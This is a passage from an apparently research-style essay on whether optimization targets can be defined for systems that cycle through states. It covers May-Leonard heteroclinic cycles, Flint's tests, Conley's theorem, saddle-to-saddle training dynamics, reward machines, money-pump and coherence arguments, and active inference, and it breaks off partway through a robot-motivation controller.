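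The May-Leonard model has the same problem. Let "near saddle 1" be the property of lying within some small distance of (1,0,0). From almost any start with all three species present, the system achieves this property repeatedly but never fixes it. In the worked example, it stays for 10 time units, returns 60 time units later and stays for 80, and every later stay ends too. The same holds for the other two saddles and for any small region around a point on a connection. If achieving a property were enough to make it a target, the model would have any number of separate targets.

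"Near the cycle" is a property that the system does fix, however small a distance we choose, because the quantity V from the earlier analysis falls to zero. (From such a start it never achieves "exactly on the cycle", just as the ball in syrup never quite reaches the valley floor.)

The gap between achieving and fixing closes for what Krakovna and Kumar call stable properties, in which the successor of every member is also a member. They note that one can make any property stable by adding all the states that its members later pass through. Adding these states to "near saddle 1" brings in the neighbourhoods of saddles 3 and 2 and all the states on the way, so the result is a tube around the whole cycle. If we start from a smaller region around saddle 1, the tube becomes thinner, and in the limit it shrinks to the entire cycle and not to saddle 1. (Saddle 1 by itself is an equilibrium, so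 it has no successor to add.)

The tube contains every state in the sequence but doesn't specify their order. If we ran the equations backwards, the system would follow the cycle in the opposite direction, but the cycle would still be the same set of states. The direction comes from the equations and can't be recovered from the set alone.

### Flint's tests on three competitors

The cycle easily passes the size test. It is a curve in three-dimensional space, so it has no volume. Even a tube of radius 0.01 around it would fill less than a thousandth of the cube in which no abundance exceeds 1.

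The cycle's basin is also about as broad as it could be. Every state with all three species present leads to the cycle, except those where the abundances are exactly equal. A theorem in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) implies that some exceptions are unavoidable, because an attracting loop has a hole in the middle and the space of abundances has none. In Milnor's example of an attracting circle, the exception is the exact centre.

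Milionis and colleagues applied the theorem to a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose Nash equilibria, the combinations of strategies from which no player gains by switching alone, form a closed loop. They proved that no continuous, deterministic rule for adjusting strategies based only on the current ones can bring the players to an equilibrium from every starting point. A designer can therefore choose a target set that no such rule will reach from every starting point.

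The system returns to the cycle after any change in abundances that leaves all three species present and unequal. In a review posted below *The ground of optimization*, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy points out that this recovery test adds nothing to the previous test. A system that converges from everywhere in its basin must also converge after any push that keeps it in the basin.

Removing a species is a harsher disturbance, and one would expect the system to fail. Suppose that someone removes one species while species 1 leads:

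| Species removed | What happens next | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Species 1 stays, because only species 3 could displace it | Saddle 1 |
| 2 | Species 3 displaces species 1 and then stays | Saddle 3 |
| 1 | Species 2 outcompetes species 3 and then stays | Saddle 2 |

Each of these final states is on the cycle, so its distance from the target set is zero. Strictly by the definition, the system has recovered, even though the sequence has stopped forever. The system fails to recover only if all three species are removed, because the empty habitat is not on the cycle.

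Every state in the cycle lacks at least one species, so trying to repair this by excluding such states would also exclude the target. A better choice is the property "near the cycle, with all three species present". The undisturbed system determines this property, and an extinction violates it permanently, but it still does not specify the order of the states.

The model does worst on retargetability. Small changes to α and β leave the same three saddles in the same order. Reversing the order requires exchanging the two values, which changes all six interactions between species by a large amount. In this respect the model resembles the ball in the valley. The neural version is easier to redirect, because an odour can rearrange the inhibition between neurons and so produce a different sequence, but this requires a change in the input, which need not be small.

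### The same tests with noise and chaos

Under weak noise, a system on an attracting heteroclinic network spends nearly all its time close to the network. If the noise is Gaussian, however, an unusually large disturbance will eventually carry the system away, so it never stays near the network permanently. We can then call the network a target only if we accept a weaker condition, such as the system being near it 99% of the time. The noise also widens the target set, although it can still be small compared with the basin.

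A network with a fork is easier to retarget than a single cycle. In the earlier Kirk-Silber example with noise of size 10⁻⁶, the system goes from saddle 2 to saddle 3 almost every time. Suppose a steady inflow of species 4 adds 0.002h per time unit, where h is the level at which a stay ends. Species 4 then never falls below about 0.01h, and at saddle 2 it needs about 20 time units to take over, while species 3 still needs about 35. The system therefore takes the other cycle just as reliably.

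Krakovna and Kumar suspect that robustness and retargetability conflict in general. If a small change can give a system a new target, surroundings that happen to produce that change will also retarget it. The fork is an example, since the inflow has the same effect whether an engineer added it or it leaked in.

Chaotic itinerancy is harder to assess because it is unclear which set to test. The attractor ruins are small, but the system reaches them and never stays. If we add every state that follows, the set also includes the chaotic intervals and may be large. If the chaos fills most of the basin, the system fails, like the bottle cap, because the target set is hardly smaller than the set of starting states. If the wandering stays within narrow paths, as Kaneko and Tsuda believe it often does, the system can pass.

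Whether an itinerant system recovers from a push depends on what else its state space contains. The system usually keeps wandering among the same attractor ruins, but in some of Kaneko's simulations a push could send it to a robust attractor, from which it never returned. Inoue's network is at least partly retargetable, since the researchers changed its transition probabilities by retraining only the feedback unit, although this meant adjusting many weights rather than a single memory cell.

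### Set, order and timing

Saying that a system reliably produces a sequence can mean that it converges to a certain set of states, visits them in a certain order, or visits them in that order on a certain schedule. A system can meet the first condition without the second, and the second without the third.

| System | Converges to the set | Keeps the order | Keeps the timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable limit cycle | Yes | Yes | Keeps its period, but a push can shift it ahead or behind for good |
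| May-Leonard cycle without noise | Yes | Yes, while all three species survive | No |
| The same cycle with weak noise that prevents extinction | Stays near it nearly all the time | Almost always | Only the average length of a stay |
| Noisy network with a fork | Stays near it nearly all the time | Only which transitions can occur, and how often | Only averages |
| Chaotic itinerancy | Yes for the whole wandering region, no for the ruins | No, apart from the odds of each transition | No; sometimes not even a stable average |

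Flint's definition covers only the first of these columns.

A system can "keep the order", in the sense that it recovers the rule for what comes next, without recovering its place in the sequence. Suppose the May-Leonard system is near saddle 1 and someone pushes it near saddle 2, leaving all three species alive. It skips saddle 3, then continues to saddle 1 and saddle 3 as usual, and stays one visit ahead of an undisturbed copy.

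Similarly, the system does not switch states at fixed times, but the ratio between the lengths of successive stays tends to ρ from every starting point in the basin.

### Why no score falls all the way round the cycle

People often explain a system's target with a score that the system improves at every step, the way a ball rolling downhill loses height. A heteroclinic cycle has no such score if the score must depend only on the current state and be continuous (nearly equal states get nearly equal scores).

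To prove this for the May-Leonard model, let S be a continuous score on all states, including those with missing species, that never rises along any trajectory. The connection from saddle 1 to saddle 3 starts arbitrarily close to saddle 1 and ends arbitrarily close to saddle 3. By continuity, S at saddle 3 can be no higher than at saddle 1, and every state on the connection has a score between the two. The same argument for the other two connections gives

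S(saddle 1) ≥ S(saddle 3) ≥ S(saddle 2) ≥ S(saddle 1).

The first and last terms are the same, so all three saddles have equal scores. Every state on a connection has a score between those of the saddles at the connection's ends, so S is constant on the whole cycle. For a limit cycle the proof is shorter, because the system returns to the same state and therefore the same score.

A score can, however, measure the distance to the cycle, as V roughly does. In the worked example, V falls from about 2 × 10⁻⁴ at the start of the first stay to about 3 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁶ at the ends of the first three stays. V distinguishes states on the cycle from states off it, but it is zero at all three saddles and so does not favour any of them.

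The proof does not apply to the logarithm of V because the logarithm has no finite value on the cycle. Near every saddle, it falls at the same rate, 0.4 per time unit. It therefore measures elapsed time, and saying that the system "minimizes" it means only that time passes. A count of completed rounds would also keep changing, but it depends on the system's history rather than its current state.

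These observations are a special case of a theorem that Charles Conley published in 1978, which uses a loose notion of return called chain recurrence. A state is chain recurrent if the system can return to it with the help of occasional jumps, however small we require the jumps to be. Milionis and colleagues compare the jumps to a computer's rounding errors, manipulated by an adversary to make us believe we are on a cycle.

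On the May-Leonard cycle, a state on a connection never returns by itself, because it converges to the next saddle. Three tiny jumps can bring it back, one at each saddle to move it onto the next connection. Every state on the cycle is therefore chain recurrent. Weak noise has the same effect as these jumps and makes the return actually happen.

Conley's theorem applies to any continuous system on a closed and bounded state space. It guarantees a continuous score that falls along every trajectory outside the chain recurrent set and is constant on each connected piece of that set. *Notes on Chain Recurrence and Lyapunonv Functions* (2017) proves a version for discrete steps by adding up one function for each attractor. Each function is 0 on its attractor, 1 on the states that never approach it, and falls along trajectories between the two.

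In the May-Leonard model with abundances of at most 1, the recurrent part has three pieces: the empty habitat, the coexistence point and the cycle. They could have scores of 1, 1/2 and 0. The score explains why the system leaves the first two and approaches the third. It cannot explain the order in which the system visits the saddles, because they all lie in one piece. The same applies to attractor ruins if the system can travel from any of them to any other. *The random case of Conley's theorem* (Liu, 2007) extended the result to systems with noise, where the score is again constant along each trajectory in the recurrent part.

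Chain recurrence can also link states that have little to do with one another. On the flat plain, where the ball never moves by itself, small jumps can take it anywhere. *A Conley-type decomposition of the strong chain recurrent set* (2017) discusses a stricter version by Robert Easton, in which the jumps must be small in total. Crossing a metre of flat ground takes jumps that add up to at least a metre, so the stricter version doesn't link distant points on the plain. It still links the saddles of the heteroclinic cycle, because the system's own motion covers almost all the distance and the three jumps can be as small in total as we like.

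### Learning that passes from saddle to saddle

A system can visit a series of saddles while its score keeps falling, if the series never returns to its start. Training a neural network by gradient descent is an example. If each step changes the network's weights only slightly, the loss (a measure of its error) always falls, so training cannot follow a heteroclinic cycle. For a class of three-dimensional systems that follow a gradient, *An Elegant Analytical Resolution of the Sprott-Zeraoulia Conjecture* (2026) shows that the only chain recurrent states in any bounded invariant set are the equilibria.

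Training can still linger near one saddle after another. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes how this happens when the initial weights are very small. The network starts near the saddle at which all weights are zero and stays there for many steps, until it escapes and the loss drops suddenly. If the network is still too simple to fit the data, it approaches another saddle with a lower loss, and the process repeats until it reaches a minimum.

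Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, analyse a case simple enough to solve exactly. The network multiplies its input by two matrices of adjustable weights, and its task is to make their product equal a given matrix C. The singular values σ of C measure the strengths of the separate relationships between inputs and outputs that the network has to learn. With initial weights whose squares are of order ρ, the part of the network that represents one such relationship grows like ρ exp(2σt). It becomes noticeable at the time

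t = ln(1/ρ)/(2σ),

so the network learns the strongest relationships first.

Suppose that C has the singular values 4, 2 and 1, and that ρ is 10⁻⁸. If we treat each drop in loss as instantaneous, training proceeds as follows:

| Time | Singular values learned so far | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.3 | None | 10.5 |
| 2.3 to 4.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 4.6 to 9.2 | 4 and 2 | 0.5 |
| After 9.2 | All three | 0 |

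The network stays near a saddle during each of the first three periods. The time it stays depends on the logarithm of the initial size, as dwell times near the saddles of a heteroclinic cycle do. But each saddle has a lower loss than the one before, so the network can never go back. The sequence ends at a minimum, which is the target in Flint's sense.

Even in this simple case, some progress does not show in the loss. Martin and colleagues found that the network's internal directions align with those of C early, while the loss is still at its initial value. The waiting time is logarithmic only for networks with two layers. For a network with L layers that are already aligned, the wait before the first drop in the loss grows like ρ^(−(L − 2)/2). With three layers and ρ = 10⁻⁸, this factor is 10,000, compared with 18 for the logarithm.

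Nonlinear networks can follow the same pattern. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) studies two artificial neurons that learn to imitate given ones. Both first turn towards the same direction, then grow until the network is close to a saddle, and separate only when the network escapes it. For larger networks, most of the evidence is the long plateaus and sharp drops in the loss curve. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs for certain simple networks but describes a proof covering all of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

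An observer who sees only a plateau, a sudden change and another plateau cannot tell a descent from a cycle. A return to an earlier state can distinguish them. If the system comes back very close to a state it has left, every continuous score must be close to its earlier value, so no such score can have fallen much overall. But the observer has to measure the whole state, because a system can look the same when a hidden variable has changed.

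### Objections to defining targets by convergence

Khetarpal, Lyle and colleagues (2025) point out that it is notoriously difficult to decide whether a rock, a thermostat or a robot has agency. Definitions based on convergence replace this question with one about attractors, and critics disagree about what that leaves out.

The research group Dovetail accepts the replacement, even for trivial systems. *Defining optimization*, a page on its wiki, counts attractors as optimizers and reserves the more interesting cases for a narrower class, agents. It acknowledges that most people expect optimization to be surprising or impressive, and that simple attractors are not what interests them about it. The position is reasonable, because surprise depends on the observer and is therefore a poor criterion for a definition. On this view the May-Leonard cycle is an optimizer, though not an interesting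 one. This is easy to accept but settles little, because the target it assigns to the system is the loop without the order in which the system moves around it.

According to the same page, typical trajectories in an ergodic system eventually spread out over the whole state space, so any optimization can only be temporary. A noisy network is similar if its noise can eventually carry it anywhere. Whether it has a target, and which one, then depends on the period we consider. The target is a saddle during one stay and the network as a whole over many stays. In *About this wiki*, Altair asks readers to take the wiki's statements about optimization as opinions, and the choice of period does seem to be a matter of convention.

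A more radical objection is that any trajectory can count as its own target, because someone could always say afterwards that the system was aiming for whatever it did. Dovetail mentions this problem but doesn't consider it serious. The natural reply is to name the target in advance, disturb the system, and see whether it still gets there. Billiard balls fail this test, and so does any particular long itinerary of Inoue's chaotic network.

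The order of saddles in the May-Leonard model qualifies as a target because it excludes alternatives. When one species loses the lead, either of the other two could in principle take over, so the chance of guessing ten successors in a row correctly is only 1 in 1,024. A rule that allows several successors excludes less. If any attractor ruin can follow any other with equal odds, a rule about the order excludes nothing, and there is no sequential target.

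The reply works only if the disturbances are relevant. Krakovna and Kumar first classified the empty board as an optimizing system, because stray cells placed on it die out. They then realised that the same is true of every finite pattern, since stray cells placed far from it also die out. The size of a basin can be inflated in a similar way. Adding ten variables that immediately drop to zero gives the basin ten more dimensions without adding any to the target set, even though the system's behaviour is no more impressive.

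Some aims have no target states. The AI researcher Richard Ngo gave the example of wanting to travel as fast as possible, where the aim at any speed is to go faster. Flint's essay includes a similar case, a person trying to make money, with no upper limit to the bank balance. Flint replied to Ngo that a ranking of states might replace the target set, if someone could find a way to measure how tightly the system's path is constrained without needing the ranking to have a peak. Ngo would prefer to define optimization by a system's computation rather than its outcomes.

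Ngo's traveller has a score that keeps improving but no set of states to settle in, whereas a system on or near a heteroclinic cycle has such a set but no continuous score that improves from one saddle to the next. A definition that relied only on the score would miss the cycle, and Flint's, which relies on the set, misses the traveller.

The first of Kosoy's two criticisms in the review is that target sets are too crude, because they divide states into good and bad, while a utility function can assign each state its own value. A utility function would help with Ngo's traveller, and it would let us say that a state near the cycle is better than one far from it. It would not help with the order of the saddles, because a continuous utility function over states is a score with the sign reversed, so by the proof above it cannot rise along every step of the cycle. To prefer the sequence 1, 3,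 2 to its reverse, the function would have to assign values to histories.

The second criticism is that convergence leaves out learning. Kosoy requires an agent to be able to steer towards an outcome in a class of worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. Without this requirement, Kosoy argues, "optimization risks" would include pandemics and runaway global warming, which call for quite different solutions than AI risk does.

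The May-Leonard system clearly fails this test. If a change in the habitat lowers β from 1.8 to 1.2, the species settle into coexistence, and nothing in the system works to restore the cycle. The network of Fonollosa and colleagues is a less obvious case because it learns sequences, but its training supplies a new target. Kosoy's agent has to find a way to reach a given target in unfamiliar surroundings. To do that, the network would have to detect when something blocked the next item in its sequence and try another route to it.

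## Goals defined over sequences of states

A goal can favour the order 1, 3, 2 over its reverse if it applies to histories, meaning whole records of what a system did, instead of to single states. The problem is that such goals can express almost anything, so with enough freedom one can find a goal that fits any behaviour.

### Three ways to write down an order

Suppose a robot moves among three rooms, A, B and C, which all open onto one hall. It should visit A, then B, then C, and repeat this forever, but it may wait in the hall for any length of time.

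A utility function over histories can express this goal directly by assigning 1 to every history in which the robot visits the rooms in this order forever, and 0 to all others. This function matches the goal exactly but is a poor guide, because a robot that completes a million rounds and then stops gets the same 0 as one that never starts.

Dividing the utility into rewards for single steps would help. According to the post *Utility versus Reward function*, this is always possible for histories of finite length, but some bounded utility functions over infinite histories have no corresponding reward function. The robot's goal is an example. Suppose some rule assigned a reward to each step, based on everything that had happened so far, and the rewards added up to the utility. The robot follows its route until the running total exceeds 2/3, which must happen because following the route forever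 would bring the total to 1. It then waits in the hall until the total drops below 1/3, which must happen because waiting forever would bring the total to 0. If the robot keeps alternating, it visits the rooms in order forever, yet the running total never settles. So there is no such rule.

Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time, can also express the goal:

F A ∧ G(A → (¬C U B)) ∧ G(B → (¬A U C)) ∧ G(C → (¬B U A)).

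F means "at some time", G means "at all times", and ¬ means "not". "X U Y" means that Y eventually becomes true and X stays true until then. The second part therefore requires that whenever the robot is in A, it stays out of C until it reaches B. The formula allows the robot to join the loop at any point.

If A, B and C stand for small neighbourhoods of saddles 1, 3 and 2, the May-Leonard system without noise satisfies this formula once it is close enough to the cycle, because the formula does not limit how long each stay lasts. An extinction makes the formula false. The formula therefore improves on Flint's definition, which counts the system as recovered even after the sequence has stopped for good. But no finite observation can show that the sequence has stopped. Someone who sees only which species leads cannot distinguish an extinction from a very long stay.

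The third option is a reward machine, a small automaton that reads events and outputs rewards. It consists of a finite set of states, a starting state, and rules that give the next state and the reward for each event. *Reward Learning using Structural Motifs in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the example of delivering mail to an office. The machine starts in a state with no rewards, changes state when the agent picks up the mail, and then outputs a reward for delivering it. The robot's loop needs three states:

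| Machine state | Event | Reward | New machine state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next is A | Robot enters A | 1 | Next is B |
| Next is B | Robot enters B | 1 | Next is C |
| Next is C | Robot enters C | 1 | Next is A |

All other events leave the machine as it is and earn nothing. Suppose that moving between the hall and a room takes one step, and a reward counts for 10% less with each step of delay. A robot that starts in the hall and follows the correct order then collects a total of 5.3. If it follows the reverse order, it earns a reward at every second room and collects 2.9. If it always visits A, it collects 1. The correct order therefore earns the most, but a designer who wanted the reverse order to earn nothing would have to add a penalty.

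### Memory as part of the state

Reinforcement learning usually describes a problem as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and a reward that depends only on the current step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Any finite Markov decision process with discounted rewards has at least one optimal policy that always takes the same action in the same state.

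The hall is the same state on every leg of the robot's route, so a policy of this kind always leads from the hall to the same room. If the designer made all three rooms equally rewarding, every order would be equally good. No reward that depends only on the robot's location and action can make the loop A, B, C the uniquely best behaviour.

The obstacle disappears if the state also includes the reward machine's state. Four locations and three machine states make twelve combined states. "In the hall, next is B" and "in the hall, next is C" are now different states, so the robot can go to B from the first and to C from the second. The reward depends only on the current combined state and the action, as in any other Markov decision process. *Numeric Reward Machines* (2024) likewise describes a problem with a reward machine as a decision process over all pairs of environment and machine states.

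Standard learning methods then work without modification. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes a version of Q-learning that estimates how much reward will follow each action, separately for each combined state. *Omega-Regular Decision Processes* (2023) explains that a policy needing no memory in the combined problem corresponds to a policy with finite memory in the original one.

Memory can also turn a sequence into a target set of the kind Flint's definition requires. Suppose a robot remembers the last two rooms it visited and the time since the last visit, up to some deadline. It is "on track" if it visited the two rooms in the right order and the deadline has not passed. The robot can reach this set from many starting states, stay in it while moving, and return to it after a mistake. If someone locks one of the rooms for good, the robot drops out of the set and cannot return. Without noise,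 the May-Leonard system would eventually miss any fixed deadline, because its stays keep getting longer. With weak noise, it would usually meet a generous deadline.

Some sequences require no extra memory. If the three rooms opened directly onto one another, rewarding the moves from A to B, B to C and C to A would be enough, since the current room determines the next. The sequence A-B-C-B, which Inoue's chaotic network learned, requires extra memory because B appears twice.

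### What rewards on single steps cannot express

Abel, Dabney and colleagues studied this limit more generally in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021). They asked which tasks a designer can express through a Markov reward, which may depend on the current state, the action and the next state but not on anything earlier. A task could be a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories of a fixed length. They proved that each of these three types includes tasks that no Markov reward can express.

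Their most instructive example has two states and two actions, and the agent must use each action in exactly one state. To see why this is impossible, suppose that both actions always lead to the other state. Let r₁(i) be the reward for action i in the first state, r₂(j) the reward for action j in the second, and γ the discount per step. The value of the policy (i, j) is then proportional to r₁(i) + γr₂(j), so

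value(1, 2) + value(2, 1) = value(1, 1) + value(2, 2).

Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable policies on the right optimal.

Memory solves this problem too. If the state includes the previous action, the designer can reward the agent for choosing a different one. Since the states alternate, only the two acceptable policies, which switch actions whenever the state changes, earn a reward every time.

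Another of their examples is the task "always move the same direction" on a grid. A reward for moving north would favour north, and equal rewards for all four directions would allow any mixture of them. The reward would have to depend on which way the agent has been going.

Some inexpressible tasks are less interesting. One is inexpressible only because it distinguishes two policies that differ in a state the agent never reaches. To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small environments, most with four states and three actions. In nearly all cases, Markov rewards could not express some of the sets. The share they could express fell as the acceptable policies became less similar.

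They also found an efficient method for deciding whether a suitable reward exists and constructing one if it does. The method compares the acceptable policies with every policy that differs from one of them by a single action, and expresses these comparisons as a linear program. It may need to use arbitrary numbers as rewards. If the designer can choose from only a few fixed reward values, the problem becomes NP-hard, so an efficient method is unlikely to exist.

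These results assume a fixed description of the state. A richer description can make an inexpressible task expressible, so the results don't show that any task is impossible to express with rewards in general. Abel and colleagues left rewards based on the full history for later work, and doubted that an agent could learn from them because the number of possible histories grows so quickly with their length. A reward machine largely avoids this difficulty by keeping only a few facts about the past.

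*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) notes that Abel and colleagues gave only counterexamples, whereas three more recent papers give necessary and sufficient conditions for a Markovian reward to express particular types of task. It derives such conditions for three further classes: tasks with several objectives, tasks in which the agent should avoid risk, and modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. One modal task is to remain able to return to the start, whether or not the agent ever does.

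### The money pump

A more philosophical objection is that endless cycling reflects inconsistent preferences. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a money pump, in which a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Starting with A, this person should be willing to trade A for C, then C for B, and then to pay a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again but less money, and a trader could repeat the procedure indefinitely.

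A system that moves from A to B to C and back to A seems to prefer each state to the one before. If every move cost a cent, it would lose three cents a round and end up back where it started. On this view, a reliable cycle is evidence of irrationality rather than of a goal.

The objection fails for most of the systems in the earlier sections because a move reveals a preference only if the system had an alternative. When species 1 leads in the May-Leonard model, only species 3 can take over. The robot in the hall is a better test of the objection because it could go to any of the rooms or stay where it is.

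The robot's preferences are consistent if they concern histories. It prefers a history with more correct visits to one with fewer, and this ranking contains no cycle. If each correct visit is worth ten cents to the robot, paying one cent for it is a good bargain, and the robot would stop if the price rose above ten. The money pump argument works only if being in A after a full round is no better than having stayed in A. *A confusion about preference orderings* similarly distinguishes ending up with an outcome that one really likes less than the original, which is a sign of irrationality, from ending up in a state that one will later pay to leave, which is not. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of an airline that appears to have pumped money out of a passenger by flying them in a circle, though the passenger may have got what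 they paid for if they care about the whole trip.

A liking for variety can also make consistent preferences look cyclic. Someone may eat, drink, sleep and then eat again because their hunger, thirst and tiredness change. If we include these in the state, the person has a consistent preference in each state.

Another reply, from *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that the victim treats each trade as if it were the last. An agent that looked at the whole series of offers would see where they lead and could refuse. *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) agrees that a resolute chooser, who makes a plan and keeps to it, cannot be exploited, but argues that rationality does not require anyone to be resolute. Even if this reply succeeds, it does not help to defend a cycle as a goal, because the agent protects its money by refusing to trade, and so stops cycling.

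### When any behaviour fits

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah shows that any agent maximizes some utility function over histories. The function assigns 1 to each step at which the agent does what its policy prescribes, and 0 to any other step. A robot that twitches at random maximizes a function of this kind, and so does a chaotic system that follows one particular itinerary and never repeats it. If preferences over histories can take any form, we learn nothing about a system from the claim that it has them.

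*A simple toy coherence theorem* shows how much a restriction changes this. Its agent moves between states without any randomness, and only the state at some final time matters. Suppose that the agent can reach A, B and C from each of the three, but always moves from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. If it chooses B from A at the last step, B must be worth at least as much as A and C. By the same reasoning, C and A must each be worth at least as much as the other two. All three therefore have equal value, so the agent's choices make no difference and the cycle cannot be the pursuit of a valuable final state.

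According to the post, any policy is optimal for some set of rewards if we can also choose rewards for the earlier steps. So the cycle is coherent if the goal can include visiting states along the way, but incoherent if the goal is only to reach a final state.

Between these extremes, it matters how much shorter the goal is than the behaviour it explains. Shah's construction contains the entire policy, so it is as long as a full description of what the agent does, and it predicts nothing that we did not put in. The reward machine has three states, and it predicts what the robot will do in situations we have not yet observed, provided the robot can navigate. If someone carries the robot from the hall into C when B is next, it should still go to B. If someone closes the usual door to B, it should use another. A robot that only replays recorded wheel movements would fail both tests, even though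 it follows the same path when undisturbed.

Shah similarly suggests that if an agent contains an explicit utility function, that function has to be fairly simple, and that simple utility functions seem more likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. This is plausible but not proven.

### Expecting a sequence

An agent could also follow a sequence because it expects to, without assigning a reward to anything. This is the idea behind active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues. An agent has a model that predicts what it will sense. When its sensations differ from the predictions, it can revise its beliefs (perception) or change the world until the predictions come true (action). Both reduce a quantity called free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the sensations are under the model. On this account, the brain raises an arm by predicting the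 feeling of a raised arm, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is correct.

Friston, Mattout and Kilner applied this to handwriting in a simulation they published in 2011. The agent's model contains variables that follow Lotka-Volterra equations, so each becomes dominant in turn, as in winnerless competition. *The phantastic organ* describes a version with six of these variables. Each variable corresponds to a point in space that attracts the agent's finger, though the point exists only in the model. While a variable dominates, the agent expects its finger to move towards that point, predicts how its joints should feel, and exerts forces on them until they feel that way. Plotted on a moving page, the finger's path looks like a row of joined letters.

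The same variables can recognise writing. If the agent sees another arm move but receives no signals from its own joints, the variables go through their sequence in response to what it sees. As *Predictions not commands* puts it, one neural representation can serve both to produce and to perceive a movement.

Much like the state of the reward machine, the dominant variable records which stage comes next. But the reward machine changes state only when the robot enters the right room, whereas the Lotka-Volterra variables also advance by themselves. An agent whose arm is stuck might therefore expect the next stroke before finishing the current one, depending on how strongly its sensations can delay the sequence.

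*Predictions not commands* also says that handwriting is difficult to explain as minimizing a cost. This seems overstated, because one could include the current stage in the state and define the cost as the distance between the finger and the point for that stage. An agent that minimized this cost would trace similar letters. The simulation shows that an expected sequence is sufficient to produce ordered movement, but it is not evidence that brains work this way, because the researchers supplied both the equations and the points. *Generative models for sequential dynamics in active inference* derives the prediction that groups of neurons should show winnerless competition during such movements. As the recordings from taste cortex illustrate, this would be hard to distinguish from other mechanisms that produce the same order.

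Expectations are also as flexible as preferences over histories. One could say that the twitching robot expects to twitch and makes its expectation come true. Friston and Ao (2011), in *Free Energy, Value, and Attractors*, accept a version of this, writing that valuable states "are just states the agent frequents". They also cite a theorem that every admissible decision rule is optimal for at least one combination of prior beliefs and costs. Behaviour alone therefore may not reveal whether an agent wants a sequence or expects it. An account based on expectations needs the same tests of brevity and prediction as one based on rewards.

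### Whether a value function can specify a loop

Friston and Ao make a stronger claim against reward-based theories, namely that a value function cannot specify motion that keeps circulating. They consider a noisy system that spends a stable share of its time in each part of its state space, and define the value V of a state as the logarithm of the long-run probability density there. The system's average motion then has two parts:

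motion = Γ∇V + circulation,

where Γ is the strength of the noise and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The first part moves the system towards states with higher value. The circulating part runs along lines of equal value, so it never changes V.

Milnor's attracting circle makes the point clear. Its equations were r′ = r(1 − r²) and angle′ = 2. If we add the same weak noise in every direction, the value is

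V = (r²/2 − r⁴/4)/Γ + constant,

which is highest all along the circle r = 1. The gradient of V gives the equation for r exactly, but V does not depend on the angle. If we change the 2 to −2, the system goes round the other way and V stays the same. If we change it to 0, the system has no preferred direction at all, and V is still the same. The value function specifies the circle but neither the direction nor the speed.

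Friston and Ao conclude from this that optimal control and reinforcement learning can account only for agents that end up at a fixed point and "would optimally do nothing". The robot with the reward machine is a counterexample. Its optimal policy keeps it circulating forever, and a standard learning algorithm can find that policy.

The robot's values show how this is possible. In reinforcement learning, the value of a state is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there. The value is 5.3 in the hall, whichever room is next, and 4.7 in each room. Even when B is next, the value of C is 4.7, because the robot can return to the hall and then go to B. The values therefore give no reason to choose B over C, or to leave the hall. The robot goes to B because that move earns a reward of 1. Friston and Ao are right that the value function alone does not determine the direction, but a reinforcement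 learner also uses the reward.

Their conclusion depends on defining value in optimal control as minus the total of all future costs, without a discount. If noise is negligible, the cost at each moment equals the rate at which the value changes. Around a closed loop, the value returns to its starting level, so the costs must add up to zero and no loop can yield a net gain. Discounting future costs removes this restriction.

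Adding memory to the state does not make the value function sufficient either. The robot cycles through six combined states, so the earlier proof that no score can keep falling around a cycle still applies. If the memory counted every visit, the proof would not apply, because the state would never repeat and the count would keep rising. But the system would then need infinitely many states and would have no stable long-run distribution, so value in Friston and Ao's sense would not exist.

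Friston and Ao's own example of an agent that keeps moving also relies on memory. It is a version of the mountain car problem, in which a car has to park partway up a hill that is too steep for its engine, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain momentum. Friston and Ao let the cost act as negative friction. The car expects to speed up in costly places and slow down in attractive ones, and it acts to fulfil these expectations. With a fixed cost, it explores until it finds the parking place and stays there. They then add a variable for satiety, which rises with reward and decays over time. When the car is sated, no place is costly, and it rolls to the bottom of the valley. Once its satiety has decayed, it drives back up to the parking place, stays briefly, and returns to the valley.

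Satiety distinguishes two states in which the car is at the same position, as the reward machine does for the robot in the hall. Friston and Ao describe the result as winnerless competition, but the car has only two places to visit, so it cannot show a preference for one order over another. With three places, satiety can keep an agent cycling, but something else might have to determine the direction. Suppose that each place has its own satiety level, which is full after a visit and then decays at the same rate as the others, and that the agent always goes to the place with the lowest level. The agent then forever repeats the order in which it first visits the places, whether that is A, B, C or A, C, B.

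## Agents that act in many steps

Engineers have built robots that, like Friston and Ao's simulated car, keep returning to the same places. When a robot visits several places, experimenters can carry it off, block it or send it back, and what it does next shows what its sequence depends on. They can try the same kind of interference on software agents.

### A robot with two errands

*A dynamical system for prioritizing and coordinating motivations* (Reverdy and Koditschek, 2017) presents a controller for a robot that has to keep patrolling two places. Each place becomes more urgent the further the robot is from it, and the robot heads for whichever place it is more motivated to visit instead of following a timetable.

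Let m₁ and m₂ be the motivations for the two tasks, and let m₀ = 1 − m₁ − m₂ be the uncommitted remainder. With goals at g₁ and g₂, the robot's position x changes according to

x′ = m₁(g₁ − x) + m₂(g₂ − x).

The urgency of each task follows half the squared distance to its goal, with some lag. Multiplying the urgency by an adjustable gain gives u₁ and u₂, and the motivation for task 1 obeys

m₁′ = u₁m₀(1 + m₁) − m₁/u₁ − σm₁m₂.

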